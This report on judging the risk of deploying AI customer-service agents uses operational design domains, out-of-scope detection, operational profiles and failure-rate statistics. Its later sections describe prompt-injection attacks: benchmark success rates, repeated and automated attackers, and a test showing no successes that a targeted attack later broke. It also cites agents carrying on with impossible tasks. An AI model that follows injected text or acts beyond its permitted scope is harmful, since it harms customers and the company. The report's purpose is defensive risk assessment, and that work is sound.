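Makers of automated cars call a system's conditions of use its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the industry's standard terminology, defines the ODD as the conditions in which a system is designed to work. These can include the region, the weather, the time of day, and features of the road and traffic. An operator might limit a driverless taxi to one city, dry roads and 70 km/h.

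ISO 34503 (2023) sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as junctions, lanes and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include rain, light, airborne particles and the network connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. ISO wants objective boundaries, so a limit in millimetres of rain per hour is better than "no heavy rain".

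*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every situation a car might meet. ISO accepts that the real world will contain conditions that the ODD omits, so it expects a car to have a fallback for when it leaves its ODD. Under J3016, either a person takes over or the car reaches a "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes this as a state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping on the hard shoulder is one example.

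The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says a developer has to show that the car drives safely inside the domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer that can't show this may have to narrow the domain.

Regulators have adopted the idea too. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

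### Applying the idea to AI agents

Khlaaf proposed extending ODDs to AI systems in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, and there is no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf thinks it would be just as unproductive to start by evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Assessors should instead examine each intended application separately, using a domain with five categories:

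- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, from end users to those who label training data
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its data or its interface
- protected characteristics, such as age and disability
- assets, such as money, data and equipment.

These categories are more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits. The energy supplier should ask how its agent treats disabled customers, but it could hardly exclude them from customer service.

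*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a boundary that software could check. Its domain has five dimensions. Three come from existing work on ODDs: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. The paper adds authorisation (who may do what and where) and social context (restricted roles and privacy).

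In an example from Bensalem and colleagues, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit and allows the other two. The software also decides how independently the robot may act, which tools it may use, and how far it may go before a checkpoint. If conditions get worse, it restricts the plan or hands control to a person. Bensalem and colleagues only sketch this design. A customer-service agent would be harder to keep in its domain than the robot, because the energy supplier often has only the customer's description of the situation, while a hospital can record that a room is closed.

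### A sample domain for the example agent

The limits in this table are invented, like the other figures for the energy supplier.

| Condition | Limit | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Account holders who have logged in | It can check the login, but not who is typing |
| Languages | English and Welsh | Mostly, though short or mixed messages can mislead it |
| Tasks | Refunds, payment plans and engineer visits | No, it has to infer what the customer wants |
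| Tools and permissions | The customer's own account only; no cancellations for listed dependent customers | Yes |
| Spending | £500 per refund and £20,000 a day in total | Yes |
| Data sources | Account records, tariffs and the engineers' calendar | Yes |
| Model version | One dated version with one set of instructions | Yes, if the supplier offers fixed versions |
| Handover to staff | Medical need, danger, loss of heat or power, any other task, or doubt about the request | Only in part, because most of these depend on what the customer means |

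A conventional program can enforce the limits on tools, amounts and accounts, but no rule establishes whether "leave it for now" means that a customer wants to cancel a visit. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 groups of studies on AI agents for transport and finds none of the agents in sustained routine use. It likewise concludes that hard limits and safety fallbacks should stay with verifiable systems or accountable people.

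An agent can respect every enforceable limit and still handle a customer badly. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 500 simulated conversations, with tasks drawn from about 350,000 real customer-service transcripts. A conventional program checked whether the agent called the required tools, recovered if it tried a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. GPT-5.4, the best model, passed these checks in 90.6% of conversations.

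Five language models then judged whether the agent had followed the procedure, respected its restrictions and reached an appropriate outcome. They also had to judge whether a refusal or a transfer to staff was appropriate, which the program could not determine. GPT-5.4 passed in 45.0% of conversations on average, but the judges disagreed a good deal, with the strictest passing it in 33.8% and the most lenient in 58.6%. The newest models might do better, but a company would still need a reliable way to measure their performance.

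The energy supplier can replace some of the agent's inferences with checks. Before the agent cancels a visit, the booking system could ask the customer, "Do you want to cancel your visit on Tuesday?", and require a yes. Some customers will agree without reading the question, but the cancellation will no longer depend only on how the agent reads an ambiguous sentence.

The domain also needs a safe fallback. A car can stop, but an agent that stops at three in the morning may leave a customer without heat. A better fallback would keep all existing bookings, make no further changes and connect the customer to an emergency line, but it works only if somebody answers the call.

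### How well agents recognise out-of-scope requests

Leading models are good at recognising requests that have nothing to do with their job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models instructions for 21 narrow roles, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. It then tested each agent with questions it was supposed to answer and exam questions from unrelated subjects.

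| Model | Unrelated questions refused | Relevant questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 99.9% |

These models date from 2025. The smaller Haiku's results show that a company cannot assume a cheaper model will recognise the same limits. How well a model keeps to its limits can also depend on the language. Gemma-3 (27B), a model that companies can run on their own computers, refused 94% of the unrelated questions in English but only 50% in Chinese. The energy supplier should therefore test the agent's limits separately in Welsh.

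Even small error rates produce many errors over a year. Suppose that 1% of the energy supplier's million conversations are out of scope and its agent does as well as GPT-5 did. The agent would attempt about 160 requests that it should have handed over. It would also hand over about 9,400 requests that it could have handled, which is about half of all its handovers.

Real out-of-scope requests are often harder to spot than an exam question. A customer might ask the agent to move a gas meter, which sounds like booking an engineer but needs a different process. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to this example. The researchers took tasks that agents could complete and removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and people who checked a sample agreed that 94% were now impossible.

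The instructions told each agent to judge whether the task was possible before starting. GPT-5.5 carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst of the nine models with 73.9%. GPT-5.5's rate was 35.5% on tasks from simulated retail and airline customer service. Cheng and colleagues measured wasted computation rather than harm. An agent that lacks the right tool may simply fail, but if it doesn't notice the tool is missing, it may also try the wrong one. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of carrying on with impossible tasks from 54.6% to 17.5%.

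A more capable model does not necessarily stay within its limits better. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents that look for security weaknesses in computer systems and found that models with very similar abilities differed significantly in how well they kept to the systems they were allowed to test.

A company can also use a separate detector for out-of-scope requests. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) start with the classifier of a deployed system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When the classifier is uncertain about a request, a language model decides whether it is in scope.

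*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right help. More than 90% of its handovers were correct, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have. That is a good result for customer service, but the agent could still have failed to hand over nearly one in ten of the customers who needed a person.

### The same agent with different requests

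An agent can stay within its domain and still become more dangerous if customers start making more of the requests it handles badly. How often each kind of request occurs in actual use is called the operational profile. The overall failure rate is an average weighted by that profile:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of requests × failure rate for that kind of request)

Suppose that the example agent fails in 1 of 20,000 routine requests and 1 of 200 unusual ones, with one request per conversation. If 1% of requests are unusual, the overall rate is

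0.99 × 1/20,000 + 0.01 × 1/200 ≈ 1/10,000

This is the rate from the original example, but half of the failures now come from 1% of the requests. If a cold winter or a confusing price change raises the share of unusual requests to 5%, the rate becomes

0.95 × 1/20,000 + 0.05 × 1/200 ≈ 1/3,400

The agent would make about 300 wrong actions a year instead of 100, although nobody had changed the software. If the same share of these actions cut off dependent customers, such cut-offs would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 a year. The agent would reach the staff's old total of 150 errors when about 2% of requests were unusual. The staff would probably make more mistakes with unusual requests too, so a fair comparison needs their error rates for both kinds of request.

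Good handovers would make the agent's failure rate much less sensitive to the profile. If the agent passed 90% of unusual requests to staff, its own failure rate would fall to about 1 in 13,800 requests, even if 5% of requests were unusual. This assumes that the unusual requests it keeps are no harder than the ones it passes on. They may well be harder, because an unusual request that looks routine is both difficult to catch and easy to misread.

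The company also has to estimate the profile. If it reads 1,000 random conversations and finds 10 unusual ones, the true share of unusual conversations could plausibly range from 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the company knew both failure rates exactly, its estimate of wrong actions would then range from about 74 to 141 a year.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (*More Agents, More Reliable?*, November 2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through a real system whose agents read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard warnings. The researchers ran three models ten times on each of nine substances and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list matched. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 87, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 90. They also calculated the result of a majority vote among the three models.

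For the profile, they assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with one warning and 80% would concern substances with several. Each estimate is a range because it depends on what the assessor assumes before seeing the tests.

| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, the best model | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from the voted answers | 1.2% to 5.0% |

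When they then let the share of substances with one warning vary from 5% to 35%, the calculated range for the vote widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The shortage of test evidence therefore mattered more than the uncertain profile. Ten runs on one substance also provide less evidence than single runs on ten substances. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance only once, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to between 0.4% and 34%.

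Nine substances are too few to show how reliable these models are, and the researchers chose the profile themselves instead of taking it from usage records. The energy supplier can still use the method to decide whether to spend the next month testing the agent or studying its customers. The profile matters more for the example agent, which fails 100 times as often on unusual requests as on routine ones.

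### When an earlier acceptance should lapse

A new model can behave differently even if it is better overall. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes a trial in which the bank Nubank replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. GPT-4.1 had looked up the customer's data before replying without being told to. GPT-5 did so only after the engineers added an explicit instruction. It then did better than GPT-4.1 in most of their tests, though its answers were longer.

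A company that relied on the old test results would have missed this fault. Nubank reruns all its tests before it changes models, and releases new versions to 1–5% of customers first. A small release limits the harm from common faults, but will rarely reveal a fault that occurs once in a million conversations.

Giving an agent new tools creates new ways for it to fail and changes what customers ask for. Nubank's first card-delivery agent could only search for information and transfer customers to staff, whereas later versions could order a replacement card. Customers also change their requests as they learn how an agent responds. If word spreads that the energy supplier's agent readily refunds late fees, more people will ask for refunds, and some will describe their case in the words that worked for a neighbour. The old profile can therefore become out of date even if nobody is attacking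 the system.

Bensalem and colleagues list the effect of such drift on safety guarantees as an open problem. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment whenever the model, its instructions or the mix of requests changes. For the energy supplier, a workable rule would be that acceptance lapses when

- the model, its instructions, a tool, a permission or a data source changes
- the company opens the agent to a new language or group of customers
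- unusual requests exceed 2% of the total
- a year has passed since the last full assessment.

At the 2% limit on unusual requests, the agent would make as many errors as the staff did. A clerk could monitor the share of unusual requests by classifying 1,000 random conversations a month. A jump from 10 unusual requests to 50 would be obvious at once, but a rise to 20 might take two months to confirm.

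A lapse doesn't have to mean starting again. If the company lowers the refund limit, it can probably keep most of its evidence and run a short test. It should run the test even when it takes a tool away, because Cheng and colleagues found that agents often carry on without the tool they need. When a supplier withdraws the old model at short notice, the company needs enough staff to take over the agent's work while it tests the replacement. If it has dismissed them, it will be under pressure to accept whatever the supplier offers.

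### Is a narrow agent worth deploying?

A company can make its risk estimate more reliable by removing languages, tasks and unusual requests from the agent's operational design domain (ODD), but each removal leaves the agent with less to do. ODDs can help justify accepting agents only if some are narrow enough for a credible risk estimate and still wide enough for the agent to be useful.

The prospects look good for the energy supplier. The agent saves £3 per conversation. If running, testing and monitoring it cost £1 million a year (an invented figure), the company would break even if the agent completed about 333,000 of the million conversations and staff handled the other two thirds. The 9,400 unnecessary handovers would cost the company only about £28,000 in lost savings.

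Nubank's experience also suggests that narrow agents can be useful. The company runs five, each for one subject such as card delivery or credit limits, and they transfer customers to staff when a case falls outside their written routines. Customer satisfaction with four of them was about 1 to 10 percentage points lower than with expert staff. The gap was 23.6 points for the fifth, which helps people with overdue debts. Of the five agents' tasks, this is probably the closest to arranging payment plans for customers in difficulty.

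However, Gupta and colleagues report only customer satisfaction and the share of customers who needed no help from staff, not the rate of harmful actions. They also note that a company can usually raise satisfaction by passing hard cases to staff. This would also lower the agent's failure rate, but it wouldn't necessarily make the service safer, because customers with hard cases might wait longer for a smaller staff. The company should therefore count harm across all conversations, including those the agent hands to staff.

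Conditions of use are harder to bound for a general-purpose agent, because restricting it to listed tasks would remove much of its value. Its developer could still set firm limits on payments or deletions, but would struggle to state an overall failure rate.

Field data could settle the question for a particular service. The energy supplier could randomly assign customers to a narrow version of the agent, which hands over 90% of unusual requests to clerks, or a wide version, which attempts them all. It would compare wrong actions, waiting times and costs for everyone in each group. On the figures above, the narrow version would fail in about 1 of 18,300 conversations and the wide one in 1 of 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 600,000 conversations in each group, or 14 months of its normal traffic. It would also have to keep the same model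 throughout and count the clerks' mistakes as carefully as the agent's.

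## Does a failure rate mean anything when users attack the agent?

If an energy supplier assigns customers to an agent at random, the trial measures how often the agent fails people who want a boiler repaired or a bill explained. The supplier would learn little about how the agent handles someone who will keep writing until it pays them a refund they aren't owed.

Numerical limits, comparisons with staff and ALARP calculations all use the rate at which a system fails in ordinary use. Engineers can measure that rate for a pump because the conditions it runs in aren't chosen to make it fail. But an attacker looks for an agent's weak points and picks inputs that exploit them. The attacker tries again when an attempt doesn't work, and can repeat or share one that does.

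Suppose somebody finds a request that wins an undeserved refund half the time, and people use it in 200 conversations over a year (invented figures, like all those for the energy supplier). These conversations are 0.02% of the total, so the operational profile hardly changes, but they double the number of errors by adding 100 wrong actions to the 100 that the agent takes with honest customers. The average loss per error also rises, because accidental errors cost £300 each, whereas an attacker would ask for the full £500 that the agent is allowed to refund.

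Someone other than the customer can attack an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for such attacks.

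### What developers report

The most widely quoted figures come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark grew out of a public competition to find prompt injections that work on leading models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several models. Each attack is designed to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or paying out money.

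Anthropic published results for Opus 5 in July 2026. In September, it reported results for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, on a larger set of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a very similar set. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, averaged over the benchmark's scenarios.

| Model | Published by | Attacks in the set | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
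|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, September | 1,804 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September | 1,804 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September | 1,810 | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September | 1,810 | – | 8.5% |

Comparisons between companies are rough because the safeguards differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special safeguards against prompt injection, but Astra with its safeguards on. In Anthropic's comparisons, other companies' models ran as the public gets them, whether or not that included extra protection.

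The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose by about a third. The most likely reason is that the test got harder, because Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. In September, Anthropic's general safety filters could also pass some requests to an older model. A company that accepted Opus 5 in July because its rate was below 3% would have had to reject it in September.

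### From one attempt to fifteen

If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

The measured rate after 15 attempts is 20.0%, about half the 38% expected from independent attempts. Attempts on the same scenario aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that in 22% of scenarios, 14% of attempts succeeded, and that none succeeded in the rest. The single-attempt rate would be 3.1% and the 15-attempt rate about 20%, as measured. If instead every attempt succeeded in 3.1% of scenarios and none succeeded in the rest, the rate would stay at 3.1% after any number of attempts. A single-attempt rate of 3.1% is therefore compatible with anything from 3.1% to 38% after 15 attempts.

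The success rate for a single attack predicts the risk from repeated attacks less reliably as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Treating attempts as independent would give 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

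The company needs the failure rate for the tasks its own attackers will choose and the number of attempts they will make. For Fable 5.1, the average of 1.0% within 15 attempts combines 4.1% when the agent operates a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it writes code and 0.0% when it calls software tools directly. Attackers who can choose between these will probably target the agent when it is operating a computer through its screen.

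The company can influence the number of attempts. If its software passes a customer to a clerk after a few suspicious requests, the 15-attempt figure becomes a reasonable guide. Limiting attempts is easier for an energy supplier than for a free email service, because each energy account is tied to a physical address, so an attacker can't keep opening new ones.

### The same agent against a better attacker

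Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker that improves with practice. Anthropic ran it on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts on the same 40 scenarios succeeded. In both tests, an older model answered some of the requests instead of Opus 5.

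Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and they risk detection each time they try. The 90.93% is therefore not a forecast for any real agent, and neither is the 2.68%. A company that saw only the lower figure might have mistaken it for a property of the model.

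An additional safeguard that inspects incoming material cut the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The safeguard removed four fifths of the risk when measured as an average over attempts, but none of the risk from an attacker who has 200 attempts and needs to succeed only once. It did give the company more failed attempts to notice.

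A test that finds no successful attacks is only limited evidence that an agent can resist attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a test commissioned by Anthropic found no successes in 720 runs against its coding agent, and a researcher's targeted attempt then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample. For no successes in 720 runs, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 ÷ 720, or 0.4%. But the runs were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so the evidence may be closer to 72 trials and the bound to 4%. Both bounds apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test, so they don't cover attacks designed afterward.

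Adding more attacks to a test doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection may be one attack repeated thousands of times. Variety matters more, and people are still a good source of it. Anthropic has found that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

### How security engineers accept a risk

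People who protect nuclear plants have never had a useful failure rate for sabotage. They use a *design-basis threat* instead, a description of the attacker that a plant must be able to withstand. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes this description. It covers things such as weapons, vehicles and help from an insider, and details such as the number of attackers are kept secret. Operators have to show that their defences would hold, and mock attackers test those defences at least once every three years. Operators aren't required to repel an enemy state, which is the government's job.

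This approach replaces a question about frequency with one about ability, but it still depends partly on likelihood, because whoever writes the description of the attackers leaves out those who seem too improbable or too powerful to plan for. The advantage is that a public authority makes this judgement once, in advance, and the operator cannot adjust it to suit its budget.

IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, grades attackers in a similar way. The owner divides a plant into zones and gives each one a target security level based on how bad a successful attack there would be.

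| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

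As with aviation's design assurance levels, the owner applies more controls at each higher level, but none of the levels is a measure of what share of attacks will succeed. This approach works for the energy supplier's passwords, logs and spending limits. It works less well for the model, because nobody has a list of controls that makes a language model resistant to a given attacker. The attacker's skill is also a poor measure of the danger to an agent, because anybody can write to one in plain language, and an unskilled person can copy a text that took an expert weeks to find.

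For the energy supplier, an attacker's access and number of attempts would be better measures than a failure rate. Its design-basis attacker might be someone with one valid account, detailed knowledge of how the agent works and 100 conversations before a clerk steps in. The company could hire testers, give them the same access, knowledge and number of conversations, and accept the agent only if none of them obtains more than £500 or reaches another customer's account. It would have to repeat the test when attackers get better tools.

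Some analysts estimate the risk of attack by multiplying three numbers: threat (how likely an attack is), vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and consequence (the loss if it does). Cox criticised this formula in a 2008 paper on terrorism. The three numbers aren't independent, because attackers prefer targets that are weak and valuable, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer.

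Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year to get a £500 refund, using any of five kinds of request. The agent grants one kind half the time and never grants the others. Its average vulnerability is 10%, so the formula gives a yearly loss of 100 × 0.1 × £500 = £5,000. If the attackers discover which kind works and use only that, the loss is £25,000. Once the company fixes that weakness, the formula gives a loss of zero, although the attackers may look for a sixth kind of request that isn't on the company's list. Cox recommended modelling how attackers respond to each defence, instead of assigning a probability to their actions.

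### Assuming that someone will deceive the agent

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Engineers can prevent SQL injection, an older weakness in website databases, by strictly separating instructions from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He warns organisations against any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

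Companies with a commercial interest in agents have said much the same. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, says no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case. A reader replied on his blog that nobody has proved this and that models with a different architecture might do better. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help a company that has to deploy today's models.

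David C therefore recommends limiting the damage, much as engineers do when they give an agent no safety credit and restrict its tools with conventional software. This amounts to setting the probability of deception to 1 and judging the risk by its consequences. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have chosen the wrong task for a language model.

The limits in the energy supplier's operational design domain make it fairly easy to work out the worst that a deceived agent could do, assuming refunds go only to the account holder's registered bank account.

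| Power | If the attacker is the customer | If an outsider's text misleads the agent while it serves someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Pay the attacker up to £500 each time | Pay the customer an undeserved refund, with no gain to the outsider |
| Payment plans | Give the attacker overly generous terms | Give the customer terms they can't afford |
| Engineer visits | Cancel the attacker's own visit | Cancel the customer's visit, unless they are on the list of dependent customers |
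| Account records | Show the attacker their own records | Reveal the customer's records, if the agent can send anything outside the conversation |

Total refunds cannot exceed £20,000 a day, so if many people exploit the same weakness and staff take three days to notice, the company loses at most £60,000. That is twice what the agent's ordinary errors cost in a year. The company can decide whether it could survive this loss without knowing how often it will happen. If £60,000 is too much, it can lower the daily limit or have somebody check the total every evening.

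Most of the remaining danger is in the right-hand column. David C relays a simple rule for it from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, if the agent reads a letter from a customer's landlord, it should lose the power to cancel the customer's visit until a clerk or the customer confirms the request.

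These limits don't stop the agent from giving bad advice, which text from an outsider could also cause. The company could keep outside material away from the agent in conversations with dependent customers, or have its staff handle those conversations. If it can do neither, David C's last piece of advice applies.

### Reasons to keep using rates

The success rates of attacks on agents are falling quickly. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's tests of agents that browse the web, professional attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of attempts on its successor, Opus 5, without safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, they never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s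 Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

These gains make attacks harder, but they were measured against particular attackers, and attackers are improving too, as the jump from 2.68% to 90.93% illustrates. A model that resists one benchmark may also fail another. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has products to sell, but if the claim is right, anyone who relied on the other benchmarks would have thought the model immune.

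A stronger argument for rates is that insurers can price burglary cover and banks can budget for card fraud, even though thieves choose their victims and learn from their failures. They can do this because there are many separate incidents, victims report most of them, each loss is limited, and insurers and banks can correct their estimates each year. Undeserved refunds from an energy supplier would fit this pattern well. Clerks also fall for false stories, so the company probably has years of records to compare with the agent's losses.

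The method doesn't work for rare attacks that do enormous harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism in the United States, and Congress had to share the risk with them. The energy supplier could sensibly budget for refund fraud using an estimated rate and a daily limit, but not for an attack that cut off hundreds of dependent customers, because people would die before it had enough cases to estimate the rate.

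Strict limits can also make an agent less useful. The energy supplier can accept them because its agent has a few well-defined tasks. But somebody who uses an agent to manage their email wants it to read messages from strangers and act on them by moving meetings, paying invoices and forwarding documents. It could do almost none of this if its privileges dropped to those of each sender. Anthropic identifies the combination of private data and the power to act as especially dangerous, but that combination is most of what makes such an assistant useful. Asking the user to confirm each important action would help only as long as they kept reading the requests. A company may therefore have to accept some risk that these agents will be deceived, and the rate at which attacks succeed in tests may be its only measure of that risk.

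### Do tested rates predict real incidents?

Whether that figure is any use depends on how well it predicts incidents in service, and there is little evidence either way. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Two tests can also disagree about which model is safer:

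| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average per attack | Gray Swan's benchmark in July, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the three models in exactly opposite order. They use different attacks and count success differently, so both sets of figures may be correct, but a company that chose the most resistant model on one test would be choosing the least resistant on the other.

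Incident rates per deployed agent would largely answer this question. Public registers can't supply them because they list incidents but not how many agents are deployed. An insurer that covers companies' agents could, if it knew each agent's model, permissions and number of conversations, and every successful attack and the resulting loss. It could then check whether agents built on models with low failure rates in testing suffer fewer successful attacks.

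The study wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose that 2% of agents built on the more resistant models suffer a successful attack in a year, and 8% of the others do (invented figures). The insurer would need about 200 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2% and 4%, it would need about 1,100 in each. It would also have to compare agents with similar permissions, because attackers prefer targets that give them access to more money. And it would have to audit a sample of transactions for unnoticed attacks.

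If failure rates measured in tests predicted losses to within a factor of two or three, companies could use them to set fraud budgets and choose between models. Otherwise, a company would have no better basis for accepting an agent than the most money it could lose if the agent were deceived.

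## How should many agents failing at once be judged?

The most a company could lose to a deceived agent depends on how many conversations the deception affects. Every copy of the energy supplier's agent runs the same model with the same instructions, so a fault or a trick that works once can work thousands of times on the same day.

A yearly average doesn't show whether errors are scattered or come all at once. The invented agent wrongs 100 customers a year, one at a time. Suppose another version made no scattered errors, but once in 20 years a faulty update led it to wrong 2,000 customers in a day. (The agent has about 2,700 conversations on an average day, so the update would have to spoil most of them.) Both versions average 100 wronged customers a year, so each of the 400,000 customers faces the same individual risk of 1 in 4,000 a year. The versions differ only in societal risk, the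 yearly chance of events that harm many people at once.

### Reading an F-N curve

Engineers plot societal risk as an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of people harmed, N, and the vertical axis shows how many events a year harm at least N people, F. A point at N = 10 and F = 0.01 means that accidents harming at least ten people happen once in 100 years on average. The curve never rises from left to right, because every event that harms at least 20 people also harms at least ten. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a review for the European Maritime Safety Agency, notes that people often find this cumulative form confusing.

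For the scattered errors, F is 100 at N = 1 and zero for larger N. For the faulty update, F is 0.05 from N = 1 to N = 2,000 and zero above that. The sum of F over all values of N is the average number of people harmed per year, which is 100 in both cases.

To turn the graph into an acceptance criterion, a regulator draws a line that the curve must stay below. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form as

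F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α

where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. Both axes are usually logarithmic, which makes the line straight, with a slope of −α. A slope of −1 is neutral to size, since an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. A slope of −2 is averse to large accidents, and requires the same accident to be 100 times as rare.

The table applies six such lines to accidents that kill 1,000 people or more. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) reports the Norwegian line as an example used by offshore operators. The other five come from Spouge and Skjong.

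| Activity | Highest F | Slope | 1,000 or more deaths, at most once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous goods, Britain | 0.1 ÷ N | −1 | 10,000 years |
| Offshore oil and gas, Norway (risk to outsiders) | 0.01 ÷ N | −1 | 100,000 years |
| Industrial plants, Hong Kong | 0.001 ÷ N | −1 | 1 million years |
| Road tunnels, Denmark | 0.4 ÷ N² | −2 | 2.5 million years |
| Industrial plants, Flanders | 0.01 ÷ N² | −2 | 100 million years |
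| Industrial plants, Netherlands | 0.001 ÷ N² | −2 | 1 billion years |

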